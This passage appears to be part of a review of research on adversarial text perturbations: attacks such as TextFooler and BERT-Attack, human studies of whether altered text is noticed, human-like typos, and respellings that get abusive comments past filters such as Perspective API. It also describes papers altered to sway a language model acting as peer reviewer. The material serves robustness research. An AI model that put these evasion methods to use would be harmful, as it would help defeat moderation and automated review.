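Morris and colleagues tested whether existing attacks met these constraints. One was TextFooler, the attack that produced the "gargantuan" example, which replaces important words with supposed synonyms until the model's answer changes. The target model was BERT, released in 2018, which they had trained to label reviews as positive or negative. The results are now of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

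They showed online workers a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences from film reviews and asked, "Is this text real or computer-altered?" The workers gave ten answers for each of 100 altered sentences and were right 69.2% of the time. Workers who couldn't tell the difference would have averaged 50%. In their later study, Dyrmishi and colleagues had 378 people judge altered texts.

The accuracy figure combines answers about altered and unaltered sentences. The workers labelled TextFooler's sentences as computer-altered in 570 of 1,000 answers, a suspicion rate of 57%. They said the same about untouched originals in 186 of 1,000 answers, or 18.6%. A suspicion rate means little without the rate for originals, because some readers will suspect any text once a researcher has raised the possibility that it was altered.

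Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of the attack, called TFAdjusted. They kept TextFooler's search method and tightened the rules for acceptable changes:

- **Word similarity.** The attack represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. TextFooler's minimum was 0.5. Morris and colleagues asked people which word swaps preserve a sentence's meaning in general, and raised the minimum to 0.9.
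- **Sentence similarity.** They applied the same kind of measure to the whole passage and set the minimum at 0.98, a level at which people agreed on average that the meaning was intact.
- **Grammar.** They added a grammar checker, which rejected any change that introduced an error it could detect.

One reviewer credited a film with "some clever bits". TextFooler changed this to "some clever smithereens", and TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits". "Traits" is still a little odd, but a reader could plausibly take it for the reviewer's own word choice.

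With the stricter rules, the workers' accuracy fell to 58.8%. If s is the suspicion rate for altered text, b is the rate for originals, and the workers see equal numbers of each, then:

accuracy = ½ × s + ½ × (1 − b), so s − b = 2 × accuracy − 1

The gap between altered and original text was 38.4 percentage points for TextFooler (57.0 minus 18.6) and 17.6 points for TFAdjusted. TFAdjusted's stricter rules cut the gap by more than half, but the workers still did better than chance.

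None of the new rules measures suspicion. The altered sentences probably became less suspicious because the replacement words fitted better and were fewer. TFAdjusted changed 11.1% of the words in a film review, compared with 18.9% for TextFooler. The workers also saw only successful attacks, and under the strict rules those came from the minority of reviews where a mild change was enough to fool BERT.

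### What the stricter rules did to the attack

The stricter attack succeeded far less often. The table below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on long film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and the single sentences from film reviews that the workers judged (MR). Its last three rows come from an ablation, in which Morris and colleagues removed one of the three rules at a time.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
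|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| TFAdjusted, all rules | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Without word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 |
| Without sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 |

The word-similarity rule caused most of the drop in the attack's success. Without it, the attack on long film reviews was as successful as the original TextFooler, even though the other two rules were still in force. Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on substitutes that people would not accept as equivalent to the original words.

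Removing the grammar checker raised success by only about one point on each dataset, because the two similarity rules had already excluded most of the changes it would have rejected. On its own, TextFooler had added grammatical errors to 28% of the short film reviews and 61% of the business reviews.

In their ablation, Morris and colleagues measured how often each version of the attack succeeded, but they did not ask workers to judge the sentences again. The ablation therefore shows which rule stopped the attack, but it does not show which rule made the altered text less suspicious.

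### Readers who see both versions

Readers who see the original next to the altered text can notice a change and can also object to it. Researchers often measure only one of these reactions.

In another survey, Morris and colleagues showed workers both versions side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. The highlighting ensured that workers noticed the changes, so their answers show only whether they minded them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's changes averaged between 3.05 and 3.41 on the three datasets, close to "not sure". TFAdjusted's averaged between 3.94 and 4.18, roughly "agree". The workers often disagreed with each other, and on examples from TextFooler and an older attack, only about half of the ten judges chose the most common answer.

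Morris and colleagues warn against asking people how "similar" two sentences are, because people give high scores to sentences that share most of their words even if the meanings differ. A survey that asks about similarity could therefore make a synonym attack look successful even when it changes the meaning.

Research on misspelled words can confuse changes that don't hinder reading with changes that readers don't notice. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) argues that changes to characters could be imperceptible because, in psychological experiments dating back to 1976, jumbled letters inside words may not affect readers. It also says that experts disagree about how much of this noise people perceive. But someone can read "graet" without difficulty and still notice the error. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) words its finding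 more carefully. It reports that when characters were replaced with visually similar ones, the performance of NLP models dropped substantially, while people were "only mildly or not at all affected". This is evidence of how well people can read the altered text, but it doesn't show whether they see the change.

Readers comparing both versions would see no change in sentence (2). They would notice the typos in sentence (3), but few would think the typos change the customer's opinion. Most would also accept sentence (4) as a fair rewording, although "the service" is not quite the same as "the staff". They would notice "gargantuan" in sentence (1) at once, and many would object to it.

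### Looking for altered passages in scientific papers

A more recent test used much longer texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied scientific papers altered to influence a language model acting as peer reviewer. To test whether people could spot the alterations, they recruited 31 master's and PhD students who knew the subject.

The participants first saw two papers and had to choose which one had been altered. They then saw a single paper, learned that it contained a particular kind of alteration, and had to mark the paragraph where they thought it was. Both times, they could answer that they couldn't tell. The table shows, in percent, how often they were right and how often they chose not to guess.

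| Kind of change | Picked the right paper | Couldn't tell | Found the paragraph | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | 62 | 55 | 96 | 14 |
| Stray punctuation (PuncAttack) | 88 | 41 | 69 | 10 |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 63 | 45 | 26 | 7 |
| Substitutes from a language model (BERT-Attack) | 50 | 72 | 8 | 10 |
| Biblical style (StyleAdv) | 73 | 24 | 21 | 34 |

In several rows, the correct answers and the "couldn't tell" answers add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figures must leave out the people who didn't guess. The share of all participants who picked the altered paper gives a clearer idea of how many noticed. For BERT-Attack, 28% guessed and half of them were right, so that share is only about 14%. It is about 28% for misspellings, 35% for TextFooler, 52% for stray punctuation and 55% for biblical style. The groups who guessed are small. Only about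 14 people guessed in the misspelling test, so their 62% accuracy is not clearly better than chance.

Few participants could say which of two long papers contained misspellings, but about 83% found the right paragraph once they knew what to look for.

Lin and colleagues describe attacks such as StyleAdv, which rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible, as "designed to be imperceptible to human readers". Yet three-quarters of the participants were willing to guess which paper StyleAdv had altered, and most of those who guessed were correct. The attack tries to preserve meaning, which again is different from hiding the change.

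Neither stage measures how often reviewers would suspect a change, because the participants knew they were looking at an altered paper. An ordinary reviewer gets no warning and has no clean paper for comparison. The percentages could therefore overstate how many reviewers would suspect anything, and a reviewer who noticed a typo might just attribute it to a careless author.

### Two arguments for hidden changes

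Researchers have two main reasons for wanting changes to go unnoticed. One concerns the correct answer, and *Finite-context Indexing* sets out most of it:

1. The correct answer for a text is the one that people would give.
2. If people cannot perceive a change, they will give the same answer for both versions.
3. The correct answer therefore stays the same, and a model that abandons it because of the change has made an error.

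This works well for text that looks identical on screen, since nobody could reasonably label the original review positive and sentence (2) negative. It also saves a lot of work, because the researcher can reuse the old label without asking anyone. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) say that early research focused on tiny changes to images partly because a researcher can transfer the label from one input to another if the two are close enough.

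The argument fails for text that is merely unsuspected, such as the review with "dreadful" in place of "great". The peer-review study gives a real example of BERT-Attack, the change that participants found hardest to spot. It replaces "implicit relation discovery" with "explicit relation discovery", which is good English but means the opposite.

A visible change can leave the answer intact. People can see the typos in sentence (3) and will still call the review positive. *Finite-context Indexing* says only that people's answers might change when they perceive a difference, which is a reason to ask them, not to reject every visible change.

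The other argument concerns security, and *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, gives a version of it:

1. An attacker wants an altered text to fool a system that people actually use.
2. A person or a grammar checker will examine the text.
3. If they notice something wrong, the attack will fail.
4. The attacker therefore has to keep the change hidden.

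According to the survey, text with invalid words or faulty syntax is unlikely to work against a real system because it is so easy to spot, and it is acceptable only in examples used to train a model to be more robust.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues questioned the security argument by asking what real attackers do. Their cases mostly involve images, sound and software, but several also apply to text.

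In many attacks, nobody inspects the input before the model processes it. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face doesn't have to fool a person. Even if someone sees the input, they may want the attack to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers will accept a cropped picture or an odd border as long as they can watch the fight. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text, in which people who download an illegal PDF know that someone has altered it and don't care.

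The usual rules also assume that the attacker starts with a particular text and must stay close to it. But spammers can write a message from scratch, with no original to resemble, as long as it delivers the advertisement and gets through the filter.

To organise these cases, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of attacker by what they are free to submit:

- a given input with a change that people cannot detect;
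- a given input with any change that preserves its content;
- any input that looks real to a person;
- any input that carries the required content, such as an advertisement;
- any input at all.

They found realistic examples of every kind of attacker except one who needs an undetectable change. A subtle change may help such an attacker because it makes the attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But if it doesn't work, a real attacker can make a bigger one.

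They also showed that protection against small changes may not extend to obvious ones. They tested a model for recognising handwritten digits that was, at the time, the best defended against small changes to pixels. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, the model withstood none of the attacks. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of only six attempts. The experiment used small images of digits, so it doesn't prove that language models behave the same way, but it does show that a good score on unnoticed changes is not enough to call a system secure.

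Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) brought the objection to NLP in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* Many people who want to get a text past a filter have no reason to hide their changes. Someone posting abuse needs the target to understand the insult, and visible symbols in the middle of a word may not prevent that.

Gilmer and colleagues had failed to find a case that required an undetectable change. Three years later, *Bad Characters* described possible motives for making one. In one scenario, a government uses altered text to stop a social media company's software from translating and flagging posts that incite violence. Hidden changes would help because the posts would look normal to everyone. But the intended readers could probably also read posts with a few strange letters, so even this attacker does not strictly need the changes to be hidden.

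The objection is strong against the claim that hidden changes are the main security threat, but much weaker against studies with other aims. Goodfellow, Gilmer's co-author, notes in the same paper that researchers can still learn how neural networks work by studying small changes, whether or not any attacker would use those changes.

### When a person checks the text

In some settings, a person checks the text and will act on what they notice. Gilmer and colleagues describe an entrance with face-recognition cameras and guards who look out for suspicious behaviour. An intruder has to fool the camera without wearing anything that the guards would question. Journal editors, content moderators and teachers marking homework play a similar role for text. An author who alters a paper to win over an automated reviewer also has to avoid changes that the human editor would question.

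This is a fair reply to the claim that attackers never need to hide, but it supports a weaker requirement than many researchers impose. The guard has never seen the intruder without the disguise, and the editor has never seen the paper before the author altered it. What they see has to look genuine, but it doesn't have to resemble the original. A test for this setting should show readers one version and measure how often they suspect it was altered. A comparison makes sense only if the checker has both versions, as an editor might when an author resubmits a paper.

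The result also depends on how hard the checker looks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people's ability to tell two images apart depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to find differences. The same must be true of text. A moderator with five seconds per review may miss what a student with clear instructions and plenty of time would find.

Finally, a checker who notices a change may not object to it. A moderator on a restaurant site will see "graet" and "freindly" in sentence (3) but almost certainly publish the review anyway, because customers make such mistakes every day. A journal editor who found the same two words in an abstract might send the paper back. A study of a real checkpoint should therefore record both whether the checker notices the change and whether they accept, correct or reject the text.

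## Natural as human-like: errors and rewordings people make

Typos such as "graet" and "freindly" are easy to notice, but they are natural in the human-like sense because they resemble errors people make.

To apply this definition, researchers need to know what people write. Some collect real errors, some simulate a keyboard, and some ask users what they have seen. In every method, some features of the text are copied from human writing, and a program or the researcher decides the rest.

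### Three separate questions

Whether a change is human-like is easy to confuse with how and why it came about. It helps to ask three things about any change:

- Did a person make it?
- Does it resemble changes that people produce?
- Did someone make or select it to fool a model?

*CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of respellings found online, treats these questions separately. Its definition of a perturbation covers changes made by people and by machines, and it doesn't require the model's answer to change. The table shows how the answers to these questions can differ.

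| Change | Made by a person? | Human-like? | Meant to fool a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer types "freindly" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A program imitates a typing slip and produces "freindly" | No | Yes | No |
| A program replaces a random letter and produces "fqiendly" | No | Hardly | No |
| Someone respells an insult to get it past a filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attack replaces "great" with "gargantuan" | No | Hardly | Yes |
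| A paid worker swaps words until a model fails | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |

Being human-like is also a matter of degree and depends on which people the researcher has in mind. A spelling mistake typical of someone learning German would look odd in a German novelist's email. Even when a test uses errors that the right group of writers makes, it can put them in the wrong places or repeat them far too often.

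### Collecting real errors

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tests translation models on errors that people really make. Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with correct translations, so they made one. They took French errors from the edit history of Wikipedia, German ones from Wikipedia edits and learners' texts, and Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. From these they built a table of known errors for each word. They then replaced every word in transcripts of TED talks that had an entry in the table, choosing an error at random if the word had several.

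The tables covered 41% of the words in the French test text, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. Belinkov and Bisk scored the translations into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). One model's score fell from 42.5 to 17.4 on French, from 34.8 to 14.0 on German and from 26.0 to 10.2 on Czech.

A simulated keyboard typo in every word did even more damage, reducing the French score to 8.3. But the real errors affected fewer than half of the words, so this comparison doesn't show that real errors are milder.

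The human errors also differed in content from the ones made by programs. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German human errors and found that 34% came from spelling a word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" (nevertheless), and 32% from leaving out letters, such as "Babysiter". Their programs, which scrambled letters or replaced one with its neighbour on the keyboard, did not directly produce sound-based misspellings or missing letters.

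Training on simulated errors did not help with real ones. A German model trained on keyboard typos scored 33.3 on new text with keyboard typos but only 13.9 on text with real errors, about the same as a model trained on clean text. A model trained on real errors scored 34.6 on them. It may have done well partly because it learned particular misspellings, since the training and test errors came from the same table.

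A later paper using the same translation benchmark had more hopeful results. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that adding simulated errors to the training data significantly improved translations of text with many real misspellings. But the benefit seems to depend on the model and how the researchers generate the errors.

Belinkov and Bisk's test uses errors that people really made, but their placement and frequency are artificial. Someone who confuses two French words that sound alike does so in particular sentences, whereas the program inserts the error wherever the word occurs. It also picks a rare misspelling as often as a common one, and it can combine the mistakes of a dozen writers in one sentence.

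### Collecting deliberate respellings

People also misspell words on purpose, for emphasis, as a joke or to avoid a filter. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 respellings from about 18 million texts, many of them hateful comments or sensitive search queries. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code for its sound and groups words with the same code. To find respellings of "republican", it looks in the word's group for forms that differ by only a few characters, such as "republikan".

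Le and colleagues then tested how many of a program's misspellings people use. They had ANTHRO and three older attacks generate respellings of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for the results in 34 million comments on online news. They found 55.7% of ANTHRO's respellings, 7.1% of those from TextBugger, an attack designed to imitate human typos, and less than 0.3% of those from each of the other two attacks. In a second search, limited to five common swear words and to respellings that at least 50 people had used on Reddit, the figures were 82.4% for ANTHRO and 51.6% for TextBugger.

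This test is useful because it checks human-likeness against actual writing and needs no raters. It can underestimate human-likeness, since people may use a respelling that doesn't appear in the searched comments, and it can also overestimate it, since a string that someone typed once may have meant something else.

Le and colleagues also showed people pairs of altered comments, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and asked which was more likely to be written by a human. The raters chose ANTHRO's significantly more often. Their reasons included that its changes looked like genuine typos, kept the sound of the word, or were familiar from Reddit and YouTube. Some raters searched Reddit to see how often people used a spelling. This comparison did not measure how close either attack came to genuine comments.

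In ANTHRO's attacks, people supplied the respellings, and a program chose which words to change and which respelling to use. Le and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used service for detecting abusive comments. When they replaced 25% of the words in each comment with randomly chosen human respellings, its precision (the share of flagged comments that were abusive) fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and with 50% replaced it fell to 0.82. When a program searched for the most damaging edits, drawing on TextBugger's as well as the human respellings, precision fell to 0.12. Much of that last drop probably came from the search, so it is weak evidence of how the service handles typical respellings.

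### Simulating a keyboard

Collected errors run out when a word has no entry. A simulation can alter almost any word, and researchers can adapt it to new languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built one called MulTypo. Its user sets the number of typos as a share of the number of words, and the program inserts them one at a time:

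1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos.
2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and later letters are more likely than early ones.
3. It picks the type of error. Replacing, deleting and swapping letters each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting one has 15.25%.
4. It makes the change using the keyboard layout for that language. A replacement is always the key immediately to the left or right, and a swap always involves two letters typed with different hands.

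The program simulates typos using real keyboard layouts and a set of rules, several of which come from studies of typing errors. The researcher decides how many typos there are. The program assumes ten-finger typing on a physical keyboard, so it doesn't represent phones or autocorrect. It also leaves numbers unchanged to keep arithmetic questions answerable, which Zhao and colleagues admit makes the errors slightly less realistic.

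Sentence (3), "The food was graet and the staff were freindly", shows how such rules can exclude ordinary mistakes, even if they describe the typical swap correctly. MulTypo can turn "friendly" into "freindly", because touch typists type "i" with the right hand and "e" with the left. It cannot turn "great" into "graet", because "e" and "a" are both typed with the left hand. But MulTypo is more likely to alter long words, which corrects a weakness of Belinkov and Bisk's method, whose German table covered 40% of all words but only 25% of those with more than four letters.

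To check whether the typos looked realistic, Zhao and colleagues recruited at least 15 people for each of 12 languages. Each person judged 30 sentences as natural or unnatural, half altered by MulTypo and half by a simpler program that ignored keyboard layout. On average, English raters rated 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the simpler program's. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where it averaged 6.0 and the simpler program 6.6. In all languages, people found sentences less natural as the number of typos rose.

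The instructions gave MulTypo an advantage because they defined natural typos as realistic mistakes on a physical keyboard, such as those influenced by adjacent keys, which is close to how MulTypo works. Raters following them might reject a phonetic error like "Trozdem", although people make it. The raters also saw no genuine typos, so it is unknown how many they would have accepted. In Armenian and Georgian, more than half of the raters were not native or near-native speakers.

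Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 openly released models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters (the internal values a model learns in training). With typos equal to 10% of the number of words, average scores fell by 3.7% to 9.9% of their original value, depending on the model's family and size. Scores fell more on arithmetic problems than on tasks that only required labeling the relationship between two sentences. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores but did not make them more robust. For the Gemma models, the same rate of typos lowered the average score by 11.9% in Russian but raised it slightly in English.

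Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with recorded word changes from Wikipedia's edit history, using one small Gemma model. On arithmetic problems at a typo rate of 70%, the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's errors, 16.4 with the recorded ones and 12.0 with the simpler program's. The model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate, so the simulation was usually the mildest of the three, although they say its effect generally lies between the other two. Some of the recorded changes replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap. But the results give little reason to think that a model would score the same on MulTypo's typos as on real ones.

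### Simulating typing and speech

Many people now dictate their requests, and dictation and typing alter text in different ways. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) simulated both and tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions.

Their typing errors include hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters, repeating a letter and missing a space. They also replaced letters at random, which no typing habit would produce. Comparing these random replacements with neighbouring-key errors shows how much the human-like choice of letter matters when everything else stays the same. Accuracy fell by 3.07 percentage points with neighbouring keys and 3.61 with random letters, a small but statistically significant difference.

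The number of errors mattered far more. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, then dropped steeply. On one set of school arithmetic problems, it fell by more than 30 points when every word contained an error. Errors concentrated in a few words were also worse than errors spread over many. Three changes in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one change in each of 50%. A simulation with realistic letters but an unrealistic number of errors may therefore give a misleading score.

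A language model rewrote each written question as someone might say it, in a casual style and a more formal one. The casual version added fillers such as "um", false starts and corrections, and was about 66% longer. It reduced accuracy by 7.4% of its original value, compared with 4.1% for the more formal version and 5.0% for neighbouring-key typos. Removing the fillers did not improve accuracy.

The test uses a real keyboard layout, and Hu and colleagues planned to match the rate of fillers to recordings of podcasts and talks, or to published figures if that didn't work. A language model generated the wording to imitate speech. No one spoke the questions aloud, so the test also leaves out the mistakes that speech recognition software makes with real voices.

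Some dictation apps use a language model to tidy up the user's words before sending them. Hu and colleagues also imitated this, and a rewrite that compressed the question lowered accuracy by 24.1%. Part of the loss occurred because some rewrites changed the question's meaning. When they counted only the questions that another model judged to have kept their meaning, the loss was 14.9%. Realistic input is a broader category than human-like input. It includes tidied transcripts, which models really receive, even though no person made the changes and they need not resemble human editing.

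These results come from fairly small models and may not hold for stronger ones. When Hu and colleagues let one of the models reason before answering, the loss from neighbouring-key errors on 164 arithmetic questions fell from 6.8 points to 1.8. The loss from casual speech fell only slightly, from 6.4 points to 5.5.

### Asking users what occurs

In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier papers and their own experience to list 25 categories of change to a written request for computer code, such as typos, missing words and rephrased sentences. They showed survey respondents an example of each and asked whether it was natural and might occur in practice. They received 57 responses and kept the 52 from people who had used a language model to write code.

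Eighteen categories passed, with acceptance ranging from 50.0% for repeating a word and for swapping two neighbouring words to 96.2% for replacing a word with a synonym. Chen and colleagues say a majority accepted all 18, although 50.0% is exactly half. More than 70% of respondents rejected each of four alterations that are common in robustness tests: replacing a character at random and three ways of scrambling a word.

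The survey measured what users believe can happen, not what they type, and "can occur" covers both a daily habit and a mistake someone makes once a year. Its questions were also about categories rather than the particular sentences a model receives.

The gap between the two was largest for synonyms, the most popular category. Chen and colleagues had a program make the changes, and two of them judged whether each result looked natural. They accepted an average of 86.6% of changes on one set of programming tasks and 91.8% on another, but only 21.3% and 41.2% of the synonym changes. Respondents had probably imagined sensible replacements like the survey's example, which changed "find the index" to "locate the index". Sentence (1) also replaces a word with a supposed synonym, but few people who approve of synonyms in general would approve of calling food "gargantuan".

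Chen and colleagues rewrote the unnatural results by hand before testing any models. Their final test therefore mixes changes made by a program with changes made by people, and two researchers' sense of what looks natural shaped all of these changes. The altered requests lowered the models' rate of correct code by 4.8% to 6.1% on average.

### When people attack a model

Paying people to alter texts does not guarantee human-like changes. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people do the work of an attack program. They recruited 43 online workers and gave them four film reviews each. The workers tried to make a model mistake a positive review for a negative one, or the reverse, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. They could replace any number of words, each with a single other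 word, but could not add, delete or reorder words.

As the workers edited, colours showed them how strongly each word influenced the model's answer. After every change, the screen showed the model's new prediction and its confidence. Each worker had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes before moving on to the next review.

Mozes and colleagues ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews. Separate groups of raters then scored the results for sentiment and naturalness, each from 1 to 5. The table's sentiment column covers only the texts that fooled the model, and its query counts are averages over those that also kept their sentiment.

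| Who or what changed the words | Fooled the model (%) | Kept the sentiment (%) | Added grammar errors (%) | Queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 34.7 | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2 | 86 | 37.1 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 56.5 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 92.4 | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 22.4 | 140,956 |

Workers fooled the model in about half of the reviews, but only 58% of those texts kept the original sentiment. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate that 28% of the workers' attempts both fooled the model and kept the sentiment, compared with 92% for TextFooler.

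Raters in Morris and colleagues' study doubted that TextFooler's changes preserved meaning. This is compatible with its 93%, because a long review can keep its overall sentiment even when one word is replaced with another that means something completely different. In one example, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and raters still gave the review the most negative score possible. A worker changed the same phrase to "one of the simplest movies".

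Mozes and colleagues compared naturalness only for texts that had kept their sentiment. Among successful attacks, the workers' changes lowered the naturalness rating by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 0.67 for TextFooler's and 0.17 for SememePSO's. None of the four differences between the workers and the programs was statistically significant. Among failed attacks, the workers' texts lost significantly less naturalness than BAE's but did not differ significantly from Genetic's.

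This doesn't prove that people and programs were equally good. Fewer than 60 of the workers' texts qualified for the main comparison, and the margins of error were too wide to rule out a large difference from Genetic. The study does show that text altered by a person won't necessarily seem natural. People were clearly more efficient, needing about 11 queries while the programs needed hundreds or thousands.

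### How much the rules and the feedback explain

The workers had to replace one word at a time, which is very unlike ordinary writing. Someone rewording "The food was great" could normally write "We loved the food", but under that restriction even a careful writer may have no good option.

In practice tasks before the main one, the same workers fooled the model with 80% of the reviews they wrote freely for that purpose. They succeeded 86% of the time when they swapped single words without having to preserve the meaning or grammar. The difficulty in the main task therefore came from having to preserve both while swapping single words.

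These figures don't show whether the rule made the texts less natural or changed their sentiment, because Mozes and colleagues did not analyse the quality of the practice texts. They suspect that word-by-word attacks impose unrealistic limits even on people, and recommend letting future participants rephrase whole passages.

The live feedback probably also did some harm. In a film review, the words that most influence the model are usually the ones that express an opinion, so the colours drew the workers' attention to the words they most needed to leave alone. The screen showed them whether they had fooled the model but not whether they had changed the review's sentiment.

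Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because the programs used the model's responses far more often than the workers did and still preserved the sentiment better. TextFooler filters for replacements with a similar meaning, whereas the workers had only their instructions and their own judgment. To separate these causes, researchers would need to have people edit the same reviews with and without feedback, and with and without the one-word rule.

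### One question about three qualities

*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) instead generated new texts. It first found the words that most influenced a classifier's answer. GPT-2 then wrote a text around those words, with the opposite label as the target. The results are not perturbations in the usual sense because there is no original text, but the paper compared them with the output of two attacks that do alter originals, TextFooler and HotFlip.

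Raters judged whether each text was coherent, well formed and likely to be human writing, and these three judgments together form one measure of naturalness. The table gives the results for hate speech detection and for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. LIME and IG are two ways of finding the words that influence a model's prediction.

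| Method | Hate speech: natural (%) | Hate speech: fooled the model (%) | Inference: natural (%) | Inference: fooled the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53 | 69 | 57 | 57 |
| HotFlip | 27 | 30 | 64 | 33 |
| NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 67 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| NaturalAdversaries, IG | 73 | 21 | 89 | 27 |

The new texts looked more natural than the altered ones, but they fooled the model much less often than TextFooler's did. They could still be useful for training. Further training on 150 of the IG texts raised a hate speech classifier's score on a separate test from 55.0 to 56.7, while training on TextFooler's texts raised it to 55.6.

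The naturalness scores are hard to interpret because, as in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, one question covers qualities that can conflict. HotFlip's 27% could mean that its texts were incoherent, were badly written or seemed artificial.

The question also favours the new method, because a language model that writes a whole text will usually produce smoother sentences than a program that replaces words in an existing one. The higher score may therefore come mainly from fluency and be weak evidence that the texts resemble what people write. This matters particularly for hate speech, since many genuine abusive posts are neither coherent nor well formed and could score poorly. Gabriel and colleagues report no naturalness score for genuine posts to compare with the 73%.

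### A real misspelling in every word

Suppose a program uses a table of typing errors that people have really made to misspell every word of a restaurant review, producing "Teh fodo wsa graet adn teh staf wree freindly." Is this sentence natural in the human-like sense?

Each misspelling is one a person might make, but a person is very unlikely to misspell all nine words in the sentence. If a customer misspells 5% of words and each error is independent of the others, the chance of getting all nine wrong is 0.05⁹, or about two in a trillion. Real errors cluster, because some people type badly or are still learning the language. But even someone who misspells half of all words would get all nine wrong only about once in 500 nine-word sentences.

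Belinkov and Bisk's main test has a milder form of this problem, since it inserts an error into every word for which a human error has been recorded. It shows that the translation models translated poorly when errors people had made separately were packed close together. To estimate how the models would perform on ordinary writing, a researcher would also need to know how many errors people make per sentence and which words they tend to get wrong.

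### A disguised insult

Someone who wants to call another user an idiot might write "id1ot" so that a filter won't remove the comment. This is a human-like change because many people make similar ones, even though its purpose is to fool a model.

Not everyone would call deliberately disguised spellings natural. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* limits natural perturbations to habitual usage and inadvertent errors. A deliberate disguise is not inadvertent, though it may be a habit for some users. A company that filters abusive comments will receive such spellings every day, so a test of its filter would be less realistic without them.

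Whether a human-like change is natural still depends on the setting. "Id1ot" fits an angry comment, but a program that put the same kind of spelling into a polite question about train times would be making a change people have no reason to make there. It also depends on which word is changed, because someone avoiding a filter will disguise the insult and usually leave the harmless words alone.

Some respellings also change what the text says. Le and colleagues found that people capitalise part of a word to bring out an insult hidden inside it. If a program adds that spelling to a neutral comment, the comment may become abusive. A filter would then be correct to flag it, so the change is not valid even though it is human-like.

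## Natural as found: text that nobody altered for the test

Even when a test uses errors that people made, a program or a researcher usually sets where they go and how many there are. Researchers can avoid this by collecting existing text and leaving it unchanged.

### What counts as found text

Found text, such as the dialect review in sentence (5), is text of any quality that nobody wrote or altered for the test. A badly translated manual is found text, and so is a phishing email, even though its sender means harm. A web page that a language model wrote also qualifies if nobody generated it for the test. Such pages seem to be getting more common. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran an AI-text detector on two large collections of web pages. The estimated probability that a page was AI-generated stayed flat until ChatGPT appeared in November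 2022, then rose sharply.

Researchers mostly use found text to study natural distribution shift, a difference between training and test data that arises from how the texts came to exist. For example, they might train a model on reviews that Londoners wrote in 2015 and test it on reviews from Newcastle in 2026. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for images. It calls a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness.

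Found text usually has no original version whose label can be reused, so researchers need people to label each text. Labels from another time or place may also mislead a model. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive.

### New topics, writers and media

An early example of a shift between writers comes from handwriting recognition. Thomas and colleagues describe a competition in which Census workers wrote the training examples and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with error rates below 1% on other samples of the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students' writing.

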